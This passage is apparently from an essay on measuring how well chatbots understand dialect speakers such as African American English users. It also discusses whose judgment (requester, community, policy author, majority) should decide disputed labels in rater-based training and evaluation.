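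The raters came from the same community as the writers but had not written the messages themselves. Fleisig and colleagues checked that the raters had grown up around the language variety but did not test their knowledge of it.

The comparison between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is more reliable because the same people rated both, so a strict rater lowers both models' scores. When both models were told to imitate the writer's style, GPT-4 scored 10% better on comprehension, and the gain was about as large for the eight non-standard varieties as for all ten. If raters were equally strict with both models, the gap between varieties probably changed little, though its true size is unknown.

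These scores may partly reflect style. When Fleisig and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to imitate the writer, its comprehension score fell by 6%. The instruction may have made the model misread the writer more often, or raters may have taken clumsy imitation for misunderstanding.

### What newer studies measure

Studies of newer models mostly address other questions. *DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 17 models could identify nine national varieties of English and choose a suitable reply. The leading models were right only about 70% of the time. In *DiaLLM* (2026), two native or near-native speakers per dialect made blind comparisons of how models adapted to British, Indian and Australian English replied to casual prompts.

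*Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026) used transcripts of real interviews. With reasoning turned on, Gemini 2.5 Flash detected five grammatical features of AAE with an average F1 of 0.91. But a model can recognise habitual "be" without using its meaning to answer a question. The study had no AAE-speaking raters, and one linguist both provided the correct labels and judged the models' replies. When choosing between two replies, the linguist preferred the longer one in 72% of the cases that weren't ties.

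None of these results shows whether AAE speakers would say that a current model understands their requests. The 9% gap therefore can't be taken as a fact about today's chatbots, but these results include no newer figure.

### Three parts of a score

The average score that a panel gives to replies for one group of users has three parts:

score = understanding + severity + mismatch

Understanding is how well the model actually understood a group's messages. Severity is how much a panel raises every score by being lenient, or lowers it by being strict. Mismatch is the extra error when a panel judges replies to a particular group, for instance because the panel misreads that group's messages.

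As an invented example, let the true understanding be 4.5 for group A and 3.8 for group B. Raters from B score everything 0.4 higher than raters from A. Raters from A give replies to B users 0.5 too much, because they misread the messages in the same way as the model. Having each panel rate the replies to both groups gives four averages:

| | Replies to A users | Replies to B users | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
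| **A raters** | 4.5 | 3.8 + 0.5 = 4.3 | 0.2 |
| **B raters** | 4.5 + 0.4 = 4.9 | 3.8 + 0.4 = 4.2 | 0.7 |

If each group rates only its own replies, the company compares 4.5 with 4.2 and sees a gap of 0.3. Raters from A alone would report a gap of 0.2. Raters from B alone would report the true gap of 0.7, because their generosity raises both scores equally and they understand both groups' messages. Having each group rate its own replies looks fairest, but in this example it hides more than half of the true gap. If B raters were strict by 0.4 instead, the same design would show a gap of 1.1.

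Without the crossed panels, the company might never suspect a mismatch. Severity cancels out within each panel, so the two gaps would be equal if neither panel made errors specific to one group. The gaps are 0.2 and 0.7, so at least one panel makes such errors.

It doesn't show which one. Let m_A be the amount by which A raters over-credit replies to B users, and m_B the amount by which B raters over-credit replies to A users. Then:

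- gap seen by A raters = true gap − m_A = 0.2
- gap seen by B raters = true gap + m_B = 0.7

Subtracting one line from the other gives m_A + m_B = 0.5, but the four averages don't determine how to divide that 0.5 between the panels. The true gap is 0.7 if all of it comes from the A raters and 0.2 if all of it comes from the B raters. Averaging the two panels gives 0.45, which is correct only if m_A and m_B are equal. The true gap could lie outside the range from 0.2 to 0.7 if a panel marks the other group's replies down instead of up.

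Crossing the panels is the balanced design that Matsumoto asked for in emotion research. As in that research, the design can't establish which panel is right, so a company needs other evidence to decide between them. It has good reason to trust the B raters more if they speak AAE and also read standard English every day, while the A raters have never learned AAE.

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, use a fuller version of this decomposition for hate speech. Their many-facet Rasch model, a method from educational testing, predicts how likely a rater is to choose one answer over the next lower one:

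log(p_k / p_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ_k − β

Here θ is how hateful the comment is, δ is how hard it is for a comment to score highly on that survey question, and α is the rater's severity, where a higher α means lower scores. τ_k is the threshold for the answer option. The last term, β, is the rater's extra severity towards comments about a particular group, much like a mismatch.

They applied it to nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on comments about 14 groups of people. β was statistically significant for 82 of the 126 model-group combinations. All nine models called comments about Muslims hateful more readily than their general severity predicted. A company therefore can't assume that one AI rater, used for everybody, will treat all groups alike. The AI rater's general severity would cancel out, as it does for a panel of A raters, but a mismatch would remain.

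Sachdeva and Boudol took the comments' hatefulness from human ratings and held it fixed. A significant β therefore means that a model differs from the human raters on comments about that group. As with the table, this doesn't show whether the model or the raters are miscalibrated.

### Recording what the user wanted

Giving raters the user's statement of intent, recorded before any reply, also reduces mismatch. In the example, A raters would stop rating replies to B users too highly and would find the gap of 0.7.

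This assumes that users can state their intent fully and that raters understand the statement. If the aunt's relative explains the request in AAE, an outsider may misread the explanation too. A closed question such as "Is your aunt married now?" avoids that problem because nobody needs to interpret the answer. But the question has to cover the disputed point, and a company that doesn't know about stressed "been" wouldn't think to ask it. Asking users to correct a list of facts extracted from their message might reveal such points.

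The company could also have the chatbot restate the request and let the user confirm it. "You want to know which box your aunt, who is still married, should tick" tests understanding without giving any tax advice. A restatement that was vague, such as "You want help with your aunt's taxes", or that repeated "been married" would be useless because everyone would accept it.

Asking users to confirm a chatbot's restatement of their request reduces the problem of severity but doesn't remove it, because some people are more willing than others to correct a chatbot. Suppose the chatbot correctly restates 90% of requests from group A and 75% from group B, and everyone confirms the correct restatements. If group A also confirms 5% of the wrong ones and group B confirms 30%, the confirmation rates are 90.5% and 82.5%, so the measured gap is 8 points when the real gap is 15.

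Deliberately wrong restatements, inserted now and then, would let the company estimate how often each group accepts errors. It could then correct the rate for B users:

(0.825 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) = 0.75

The correction works only if people notice planted errors as often as real ones. A planted error that names the wrong relative is easy to spot, but people may miss a real misreading of "been" in a long sentence.

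### Tasks with a right answer

Some requests have outcomes that are either right or wrong, so they need no rating. Oh and colleagues give the example of a shopping assistant told to buy "red pants size medium". A British customer probably wants underwear and an American wants trousers.

A plausible reply is much weaker evidence of understanding than an accurate translation. Mizumoto, Fujita and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Japanese Dialect Robustness Across Speech and Text-based Large Language Models*, point out that a model told "I ate xxx today", where "xxx" is a dialect word, can answer "Was it good?" without knowing the word. They had models translate dialect sentences into English instead, which is hard to do without understanding them.

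*Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026) uses questions with fixed answers to compare models with native speakers in 12 languages. One item reads "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary." Anyone who follows the grammar can work out who deceived Lucy, so strict and generous raters would score an answer the same way.

Such tests work only if the answer key is right and a correct outcome requires understanding. A model that guesses on a yes-or-no question, for example, will be right half the time without understanding it. Even when both conditions hold, the company can compare groups only if their tasks are equally difficult. Many requests, such as those for advice about a quarrel with a friend, have no outcome that a program could check.

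### Calibrating the raters

Survey researchers have long faced the problem of severity, because people in different countries may describe the same level of health or political freedom differently. In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, King, Murray and colleagues (2004) proposed anchoring vignettes, in which respondents rate both themselves and hypothetical people described in short texts. They argue that because these hypothetical people are the same for every respondent, differences in how respondents rate them reveal differences in how respondents use the scale.

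For a chatbot, the vignettes could be a few prepared exchanges in which the model clearly understood, partly understood or misunderstood a request. If B raters score these 0.4 higher than A raters, the company subtracts 0.4 from the B raters' other scores. The average for replies to B users falls from 4.2 to 3.8, and the gap between the own-group panels rises from 0.3 to the true 0.7. Calibration would not help a panel of A raters judging everyone, because their error comes from misreading rather than from how harshly they score.

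The method depends on two assumptions. The first, vignette equivalence, is that both panels see the same level of understanding in each prepared exchange. An exchange in AAE would violate this assumption if A raters misread it. The second, response consistency, is that raters use the scale the same way for the vignettes as for everything else. If B raters are generous by 0.4 points towards vignettes in standard English but by only 0.1 towards replies to their own community, subtracting 0.4 from their ratings would make the model look 0.3 points worse for B users than it is.

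*Promises and Pitfalls of Anchoring Vignettes in Health Survey Research* tested both assumptions on widely used health vignettes, with data from 52,388 people in ten countries and 4,528 from another survey. It found encouraging results for response consistency but substantial violations of vignette equivalence between countries and between social groups. If people disagree about how healthy the person in a vignette is, they may also disagree about how well a chatbot understood someone.

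Stating the user's intent in every prepared exchange should help, because a calibration item can't anchor the top or bottom of a scale if the raters don't recognise which end it belongs to. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) reports a similar check on AI judges, using answers already known to be right or wrong. On a five-point scale, the judges scored right answers 1.59 points higher than wrong ones. When they were also given the correct answer, the difference was 3.30 points.

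### Groups that ask for different things

Even a perfectly measured gap may not come from dialect. In the invented example, suppose the chatbot scores 4.6 on simple requests and 3.6 on complicated ones, whoever asks. If 90% of A users' requests are simple but only 20% of B users' are, the average is 4.5 for A and 3.8 for B. The whole gap of 0.7 would then come from the difference in how often each group makes complicated requests.

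*Auditing Search Engines for Differential Satisfaction Across Demographics* (Mehrotra, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) found signs of this at Bing, in 32 million views of results pages by four million American users. Older users clicked more, reformulated their searches less and did better on the other measures of satisfaction. But they also searched differently. For example, 30% of older users searched for a particular website, compared with 13% of younger users, and such searches are usually less ambiguous.

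The researchers then compared people in nearly identical situations. They kept only searches for particular websites that every age group had made at least ten times. They also required users to have seen the same top eight results and ended on the same page, which they took as a sign that the users wanted the same thing. After this matching, the age differences were much smaller. Men and women didn't differ noticeably before or after it.

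Replacing ratings with clicks doesn't make groups comparable, because groups can differ in how their clicks reflect satisfaction, just as they can differ in how severely they rate. One of the measures counted a click as successful if the user stayed on the page for more than 30 seconds. A slow reader may take that long to discover that a page is useless, so the measure would overstate slow readers' satisfaction.

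The matching also limits what the study can show. It kept 1.2 million of the 32 million page views, or about 4%, and discarded searches in which the user gave up or ended on a different page, which are the ones where a group would be worst served. It would also exclude almost everything relevant to dialect, because it compares only people who typed the same query. A request phrased in a way that only AAE speakers use would have no match from another group.

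### The same request in two dialects

A company without matched requests can create them by writing one request in two dialects and sending both versions to the chatbot, which keeps topic and difficulty the same. Raters need only the standard version to judge both results, as in *DialectGen*. If the same person rates both replies without knowing which version produced which, they should be equally strict with each.

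*A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) did something similar with shopping questions such as "Is this jacket machine washable?" It sent 1,620 prompts to a copy of Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus, built on GPT-4o-mini, and found that the level of uncertainty in the replies varied significantly by dialect. Such an audit is easy to repeat whenever the model changes. But uncertainty is only indirect evidence of misunderstanding, and a chatbot that confidently treats the married aunt as divorced would do well on this measure.

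Mizumoto and colleagues used sentences that speakers of 20 Japanese dialects had converted from standard Japanese. They divided a model's translation score for the dialect version by its score for the standard version, so a ratio of 1 would mean that dialect made no difference. For four small open models given text, the ratio was between 0.90 and 0.96 on BLEURT, which estimates similarity of meaning, and between 0.73 and 0.86 on BLEU, which counts words and phrases shared with a reference translation. The measured loss for the same translations can therefore be small or large depending on the measure, so a percentage gap means little unless the measure is named.

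Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, go further and remove raters from the scoring altogether. They send a model several requests, each in several wordings, and repeat every wording many times. The variation in the answers then splits into three parts:

total variance = variance between intents + variance between wordings of one intent + variance between repeated answers

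A model that understands its users should change its answer when the intent changes, but not when only the wording does. Kunievsky and Evans tested this on five open Llama and Gemma models, using 24 estimation questions with 12 intents and 10 wordings each. Intent accounted for about 20% of the variance in answers from the two smallest models and about 50% in the larger ones. On a question about how many hours a city department spends coordinating events, wording accounted for 69% of the variance in one model's answers and intent for 16%.

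Kunievsky and Evans acknowledge that consistent answers can still be wrong. A model that took every married person to be divorced, and vice versa, would get a perfect result because its answers would depend entirely on intent. The measure can show that a model treats two wordings differently, but correctness has to be checked separately.

### Who certifies that two wordings mean the same?

Matched requests move the problem of interpretation from the raters to whoever pairs the wordings. Take four messages and record whether a chatbot treats the aunt as married (1) or not (0):

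| Message | What the writer meant | Chatbot's reading |
|---|---|---|
| "My aunt has been married for years" | Still married | 1 |
| "My aunt BEEN married" | Still married | 0 |
| "My aunt used to be married" | No longer married | 0 |
| "My aunt got divorced" | No longer married | 0 |

The total variance is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. The average reading is 0.5 for the "still married" messages and 0 for the others, so the variance between intents is 0.0625, a third of the total. The remaining two thirds come from wording, which correctly indicates a problem.

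Now suppose the person who sorts the messages doesn't speak AAE and puts "My aunt BEEN married" under "no longer married". The only message under "still married" then has a reading of 1, and the other three have a reading of 0. Intent now explains 100% of the variance. The chatbot's answers haven't changed, but it gets a perfect result because the sorter made the same mistake as the chatbot.

Kunievsky and Evans reworded each question by translating it through several other languages and back into English, then used GPT-4.1 to remove versions whose meaning had changed. Two people checked 200 of the remaining pairs. One judged that 95% had the same intent and the other 91%, but their agreement had a kappa of only 0.16. Kunievsky and Evans attribute the low kappa to the rarity of "different" labels, which does lower it. But at least one person saw a difference in 25 pairs, and both saw one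 in only three, so it is unclear which pairs had changed in meaning.

That may be good enough for comparing models on estimation questions, since every model received the same wordings. It is weaker support for Kunievsky and Evans's suggestion to use the method to check fairness between dialects. Wordings made by translation are unlikely to contain much AAE, and a filter that misreads stressed "been" could discard correct pairs or keep wrong ones.

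Automatic rewriting into a dialect has similar problems. Oh and colleagues found that an earlier project's guidelines, written by a language model, included an example that changed "She visited the museum yesterday" to "She has visited the museum." Models that followed this example learned to delete references to time, so "It rained on Monday" became "It has rained." Automatic rewrites can also be too easy for models. De Timmerman and colleagues cite 2025 work by Lin and colleagues in which models' scores on reasoning tests fell considerably less when AAE features were added by rule than when people did the rewriting. A company that tests its chatbot only on dialect generated by rules could therefore underestimate how much dialect lowers the chatbot's performance.

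People who use both dialects are better suited to writing the pairs. One person could write a request as they would text it to a cousin, write it again as they would send it to a tax office, and record the facts both versions should convey. Other AAE speakers would then see only the AAE version and answer a question such as "Is the aunt married now?" If their answers don't match the writer's, the company should leave the pair out of the comparison or ask the writer about it.

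This still assumes that people mean the same thing when they switch. The version for the tax office may be more polite, include more detail or leave out a joke, and the chatbot may respond to those changes instead of the dialect. Starting from standard sentences, as was done for the Japanese recordings, makes the content easier to control, but it leaves out requests that people would normally make only in dialect. A company could use both kinds of pair and check whether the gap is similar in both.

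## Who should decide when competent judges disagree?

Paraphrases, dialect tests and better measurement resolve many disagreements, but some remain between people who understand the text and take the task seriously. The people running the project then have to choose whose judgment to use. The main candidates are the requester, the requester's community, the people a text affects, the writer of the policy, and the majority of raters.

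*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three reasons why a developer might listen to a rater. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a chatbot on people's judgments of its replies. Raters may apply the developer's own judgment to cases the developer has no time to read, in which case the developer can overrule them freely. They may provide evidence about a fact or about public opinion, which it would be irrational to ignore. Or they may have the authority to decide, as a representative group of citizens might, even if no answer is correct. A rater with a strong claim to be heard for one of these reasons may have no claim for another.

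### The requester

The best argument for the requester is that they know what they meant without having to work it out. Philosophers call this first-person authority. Davidson's *A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs* gives the example of someone who says "Lead the way and we'll precede". Listeners understand "proceed", and they are right because the speaker intended that, regardless of the dictionary definition of "precede".

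In an earlier essay, *First Person Authority* (1984), Davidson explained why speakers are usually right about their own meaning. A listener has to infer it from sounds and circumstances, which can be difficult, but the speaker doesn't. An interpreter also has to presume that the speaker generally knows what they mean, because otherwise there would be nothing to interpret. The presumption can fail in a particular case, because what someone's words mean depends partly on the clues they gave the listener, and they may have given poor ones.

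Speakers can't make their words mean whatever they like. Davidson agrees with the philosopher Keith Donnellan that you can't intend to convey something unless you think your audience could take it that way. A requester who typed "delete the file" can't later say they meant "keep it" unless they had some reason to expect that reading.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003), perhaps the most widely accepted view is that people know their own minds more securely than they know the outside world, though not infallibly. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) described people who said they chose a product for its quality, when all the products were identical and the product's position seems to have determined their choice. Wilson later accepted that such results concern the unconscious causes of a choice and leave open how well people know their current conscious states.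 A requester's account of what they asked for therefore deserves more trust than their account of why they preferred one reply to another.

The timing of the question also matters, because recalling a past thought is less direct than attending to a present one, and asking about a belief or wish can create it. Someone who has never considered whether a world war is coming may form a belief when asked. Similarly, a requester who wanted "something nice for Mum's birthday" may see a poem and decide that they had wanted a poem all along.

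American courts treat statements of present intention differently from statements of memory. *Present Mental Condition* describes the leading case, in which an insurance company argued that a body was that of a man named Walters rather than its customer, Hillmon. The Supreme Court admitted letters in which Walters said he intended to travel with Hillmon, as evidence that he had that intention shortly before. Feinberg Alban's *statements of intent* (2012), a law firm's commentary, notes that a person could invent a memory to cover up a crime. Similarly, recording a requester's statement before the reply avoids faulty memory and later revision, but the requester could still lie.

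First-person authority is also limited to the requester's own mind. The aunt's relative can say what "BEEN married" meant but could be mistaken about whether the aunt is still married. Someone who asks for a message to humiliate a colleague knows what they want, but that doesn't give them authority over how much the colleague should have to put up with.

### The community and the people affected

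If the requester can't be reached, people who share the relevant language or experience are the next best source for what the message meant. People affected by a text have a separate claim, based on what they know about its consequences. Both claims draw on standpoint theory, which holds that a person's social position can give them knowledge that others lack. As Coyne summarizes it, only people in the right position can often anticipate how a decision will harm them.

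*Whose Ground Truth?* (Denton, Díaz and colleagues, 2021) compares this lived experience to a doctor's expertise in labelling medical images. It notes that women experience more sexual harassment online than men, and that among people who have experienced online abuse, women are more likely to call it abuse. The second finding alone doesn't show that women judge more accurately, since they may have faced worse abuse or have a lower threshold for calling something abuse. The Chicago study is stronger evidence, because the local experts could point to a hand gesture the students had ignored and explain what it meant. Outsiders can check such a claim once they have been shown what to look for.

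The community that speaks a post's dialect may not be the community the post targets. If a post in AAE insults Mexican immigrants, AAE speakers can best judge what the words mean, and Mexican immigrants can best judge what harm such posts do.

The usual objection is that members of a community disagree with each other. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) adds that most datasets that preserve disagreement record each trait separately, although people's identities overlap. A Black woman's label then counts towards the averages for Black raters and for women, but nobody looks at what Black women in particular think. Denton and colleagues also acknowledge that lived experience doesn't always follow demographic lines. They cite a 2016 study in which labels from feminist and antiracist activists produced better models of hate speech. But activists may hold views that many people in the groups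 they defend don't share.

This objection need not refute standpoint theory, because people with access to the same evidence may weigh it differently. It does rule out appointing one member of a group as its spokesperson. The number of members a project needs depends on its purpose. Coyne recommends a sample that matches the population for estimating public opinion, so a group that makes up 1% of the public would supply one rater in 100. A project that aims to discover the different ways a system could hurt people needs a wide range of raters, and one person from that group is probably too few.

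### The author of a written policy

A platform has to either remove a post or leave it up, even when only 70% of raters want it removed. The best argument for a written policy is that it settles such cases consistently and, as Röttger and colleagues stress, lets people see and challenge the belief behind the decision. Denton and colleagues generally want to hear more from raters, but they agree that a developer may ask raters to set aside their own experience when the labels should reflect a platform's policy.

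Coyne cites InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI project, as an example of raters acting as extensions of the developer. The researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. This is a sensible way to hire people to apply your standard, but it would be circular as a way to find out what the public wants. Coyne warns that a company can shift responsibility by choosing raters who agree with it and then advertising their judgments as independent.

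Writing a rule also doesn't give someone special knowledge of the facts that trigger it. Someone who bans threats can define "threat", but may still need an AAE speaker to say whether "I'm finna pull up on you" was one. The same problem arises when a language model replaces human raters, as in Constitutional AI, where the model judges replies against written principles, usually chosen by the developer. In a variant, Collective Constitutional AI, a representative outside group chooses the principles. This gives the principles a better claim to public authority, but a model that misreads a dialect will misapply them whoever chose them.

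The way a project asks about a rule can also change the result. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues in which some raters judged whether an outfit matched a description, and others judged whether it broke a dress code based on that description. Raters were less likely to say that the outfit broke the dress code than that it had the forbidden features. A company that collects factual labels and applies its rule automatically may therefore punish more people than its raters would.

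### The majority

One argument for following the majority is that it is likely to be right. By Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority vote becomes more reliable as voters are added, provided they vote independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong. The theorem doesn't support trusting a majority of outsiders on messages that most of them misread, such as the one about the aunt.

The other argument for majority rule is that it is fair. Everyone counts equally, and people who lose one vote can accept the result because they may win the next. That reason is weaker for a permanent minority, such as AAE speakers who lose every vote about AAE. Coyne also argues that raters can have public authority only if they are a random or representative selection of the public. According to Fleisig and colleagues, American workers on Mechanical Turk are whiter and younger than the population, so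 a majority of them can't claim to speak for the public.

Fleisig and colleagues think developers also confuse two meanings of "bias". A rater is statistically biased if their labels tend to differ from the value treated as true, and socially biased if they are prejudiced against a person or group. When a project treats the average label as true, anyone far from the average is statistically biased by definition. But that person may know more about the text than the other raters, in which case the average may reflect a social bias.

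A rater's error has two parts:

error = (rater's label − average label) + (average label − true value)

Seven of the ten raters in the earlier example called the "pull up on you" message hostile, so the average is 0.7. Suppose the writer was announcing a friendly visit, which makes the true value 0. A dialect speaker who answered "not hostile" (0) has an error of (0 − 0.7) + (0.7 − 0), or 0. An outsider who answered "hostile" (1) has an error of (1 − 0.7) + (0.7 − 0), or 1. A quality check that measures only distance from the average gives the dialect speaker an error of 0.7 and the outsider 0.3, even though the dialect speaker is right.

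If the writer meant a threat, the true value is 1 and the dialect speaker's error is −1, but the distance from the average is still 0.7. The argument therefore shows that distance from the average is a bad reason to discard minority labels, but it gives no reason to believe them.

Some disagreements are mistakes, which *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) traces to misinformation, misread guidelines or lapses of attention. Fleisig and colleagues also accept this. A painting of a bird could reasonably be labeled "painting" or "bird", but not "cat". To find careless raters, they suggest repeating items or including a few on which nobody could reasonably disagree. Both checks can misjudge raters when the items contain dialect. Someone who misreads "finna" the same way every time will pass the repetition check, and people who understand "She BEEN married" would fail a test item that treats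 it as meaning "she is divorced".

Chew and colleagues recommend testing whether a task has one shared truth or several coherent interpretations before training a system on it. Such a test can show that two groups interpret a question differently, but not which interpretation a developer should use. *Beyond Consensus* notes that assessments of fairness in this field are still descriptive, not normative.

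Fleisig and colleagues propose making the choice explicit by placing each task somewhere between "democratic" and "expert-driven". Setting a community's own norms falls towards the democratic end because everybody's view matters, while medical labelling falls towards the expert end because it needs medical knowledge. They add that people can reach a single decision without all agreeing, and that some conflicts disappear when a system can produce an answer that suits both sides. If one rater wants a reply that doesn't discriminate and another wants a short one, the system can give a short reply that doesn't discriminate. Personalising answers for each user only partly solves the problem, because someone still has to decide when personalisation is acceptable, for example if a user wants a chatbot to confirm a false belief.

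### What datasets record about raters

A later user can't judge any of these claims without knowing who supplied the labels and why the project chose them. Denton and colleagues found that teams gave little attention to this and often selected crowdworkers by quality scores, as if workers with equal scores were interchangeable. They recommend identifying the communities the finished system will affect most, recruiting with them in mind, and publishing individual labels along with overall statistics on the raters' backgrounds. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022), by largely the same team, develops these recommendations into a documentation framework.

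Documentation may not be enough. In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers published between 2020 and 2025 and concluded that teams often use documentation frameworks internally without disclosing social harms or uncertainty. Workers' small decisions, such as how to label a near miss, usually go unrecorded. The review also criticises using age, gender and race as stand-ins for expertise, and recommends matching raters to tasks by experience.

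Munir and colleagues' claim that majority voting typically defaults to a Western, white and male perspective seems too general. Denton and colleagues report that most American crowdworkers are women, so simple vote-counting wouldn't favour men there. Several of the toxicity studies also found little difference between men's and women's labels. Munir and colleagues gathered themes from the literature but didn't measure how often majority voting changes a label, so their review can't show how common the problem is.

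The paper's strongest proposal is to give community experts a final veto over labels produced by AI. A veto would help when dialect is misread, but its effect depends on which label the experts can block. In the Chicago data, 23.6% of posts would count as aggressive if either local expert could veto the label "not aggressive", but only about 10% would if either could veto "aggressive".

Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth*, argue more broadly that every set of correct labels depends on choices that could have gone differently. One of their examples is a popular dataset of mushrooms. Its creators cautiously put species of unknown edibility in the "poisonous" class without marking which ones they were, so researchers can no longer tell which species are known to be poisonous.

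They recommend building several ground truths for the same problem, testing systems against each, and stating where each one is reliable. They admit that this takes work but think it is necessary for using the labels appropriately. For a chatbot, one set of labels could record what requesters meant and another what the operator's policy requires. A developer could then see if a system follows the policy well but misunderstands its users. Although ground truths are constructed, some choices in building them are better than others. A poisonous mushroom is poisonous whatever its label, and "BEEN married" doesn't mean "divorced" just because a team recorded it that way.

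### What it costs minority raters

Asking the people who know most can put a heavy burden on a small group. If one rater in eight speaks AAE and a project assigns three raters to each post at random, about 67% of the posts will have no AAE speaker among their raters, and only 4% will have a majority who speak it. Having three AAE speakers rate each of 10,000 posts would take 500 hours, at a minute per rating. If the project can find 20 suitable people, each has to work for 25 hours, and in a hate speech dataset they would spend much of that time reading abuse of people like themselves.

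Some of the scarcity comes from how projects recruit. Munir and colleagues report that about 60% of potential contributors in emerging economies have only a smartphone, on which most labelling tasks are unusable. The researchers also want raters to be able to refuse a project without damaging their ratings or losing future work.

Pay can affect the labels as well as the workers. Denton and colleagues cite research from 2015 in which crowdworkers spent 18 unpaid minutes, partly looking for tasks, for every paid hour. At that rate, a worker paid $12 an hour earns about $9.23. In the same research, 94% of workers had had work rejected or left unpaid, and the companies could keep the rejected labels. American minimum wage law doesn't protect these workers because they are independent contractors. A dialect speaker who risks losing pay for disagreeing has a good reason to give the answer they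 think the company wants. Munir and colleagues describe this behaviour among workers in the Global South. A project could then recruit a diverse panel and still get the majority's labels.

Publishing individual labels with each rater's race, age, region and dialect might identify someone from a small community, but without any such information nobody can check whether groups differ. A project could publish only the trait that matters for the task, such as whether the rater speaks African American English. Fleisig and colleagues suggest methods that learn from fewer labels and give communities control over their data. They add that the burden on a community is harder to justify if its members don't get a better service in return.

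### Three cases

The table applies the five candidates to three disputes. Each column is one thing a label can record, and each cell names who should decide that label.

| Dispute | What the writer meant | How readers take it | Whether it breaks a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders think "My aunt BEEN married" means she is divorced | The requester, or AAE speakers if the requester is out of reach | Each reader | The operator |
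| A bystander reports a reclaimed slur in a greeting between friends | The writer | The friend, the bystander and other readers, each for themselves | The platform, after establishing how the writer used the word |
| A user says that a refused request was harmless | The user, whose word may be weak evidence | Each reader | The policy's author, after consulting the people at risk |

The dialect request is the easiest case. The requester has no reason to lie, and AAE speakers share a rule that settles the meaning. Outsiders have no competing claim to decide what the request means, even if they are the majority, because they disagree only from not knowing that rule. Even if the operator's rule applies however the request is read, whoever answers it still needs to know that the aunt is married.

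Suppose two Black friends greet each other with the slur in a public thread, and a white stranger reports the post. The label "friendly" correctly describes the writer's intention, and the label "offensive" correctly describes the stranger's reaction, but an average of the two would describe neither. Other Black readers may also object to the word, and the friends can't answer for them. The platform has to decide whether its rule bans the word or only its use as an insult. If the rule bans only insults, the stranger's offence is poor evidence of a violation, and the friends' account is much better evidence. The dress code experiment also suggests a danger in asking raters only whether the post contains a slur. If the platform treats every yes as a violation, it will ban the greeting without anyone having decided to.

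In the third case, a user asks how to read a partner's messages without the partner noticing. The chatbot refuses, and the user replies that the question was research for a novel. The user knows whether this is true, but someone planning to spy could say the same. Suppose that 2% of the people who send this request plan to spy, and that they are as likely as everyone else to give this explanation. The share of spies among those who give it is still 2%, so the explanation is not evidence either way.

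Among 10,000 such users, answering would help 200 spy on a partner, and refusing would turn away 9,800 who had no such plan. Neither the user nor a majority of readers can settle which error is worse. The policy's author has to decide, and should consult people who have been spied on in this way, because the partner won't be there to object when the request arrives. If the policy is to refuse, the label should record that the request broke the rule, not that the user intended harm, which would be false for 98% of these users.
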